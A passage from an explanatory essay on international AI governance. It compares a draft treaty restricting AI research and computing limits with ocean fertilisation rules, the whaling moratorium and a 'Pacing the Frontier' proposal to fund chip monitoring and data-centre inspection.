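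The rules on ocean fertilisation permit studies but restrict large-scale use. The draft treaty takes almost the opposite approach. Scher and colleagues would let people keep using existing AI but would stop much of the research, because a discovery could itself make superintelligence easier to build. The treaty would therefore block one of the main ways of testing its premise, though researchers could still study existing models.

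One provision places the burden on those who want tighter limits. The head of the treaty's technical body could change the computing limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. If the whole treaty also lapsed unless renewed, after a longer period, it could not survive through inertia as the whaling moratorium has. The drafters have a reason to avoid such a rule, because if superintelligence could destroy humanity, letting the treaty lapse by accident would be far worse than keeping it too long.

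"Pacing the Frontier" avoids much of this difficulty because it would not restrict anything yet. Governments could pay for better ways to monitor chips and inspect data centres, then abandon the work if the danger proved small. These tools would make a later agreement quicker to adopt and easier to limit to the most dangerous systems. But governments may also be readier to impose unnecessary limits if they already know how to enforce them.
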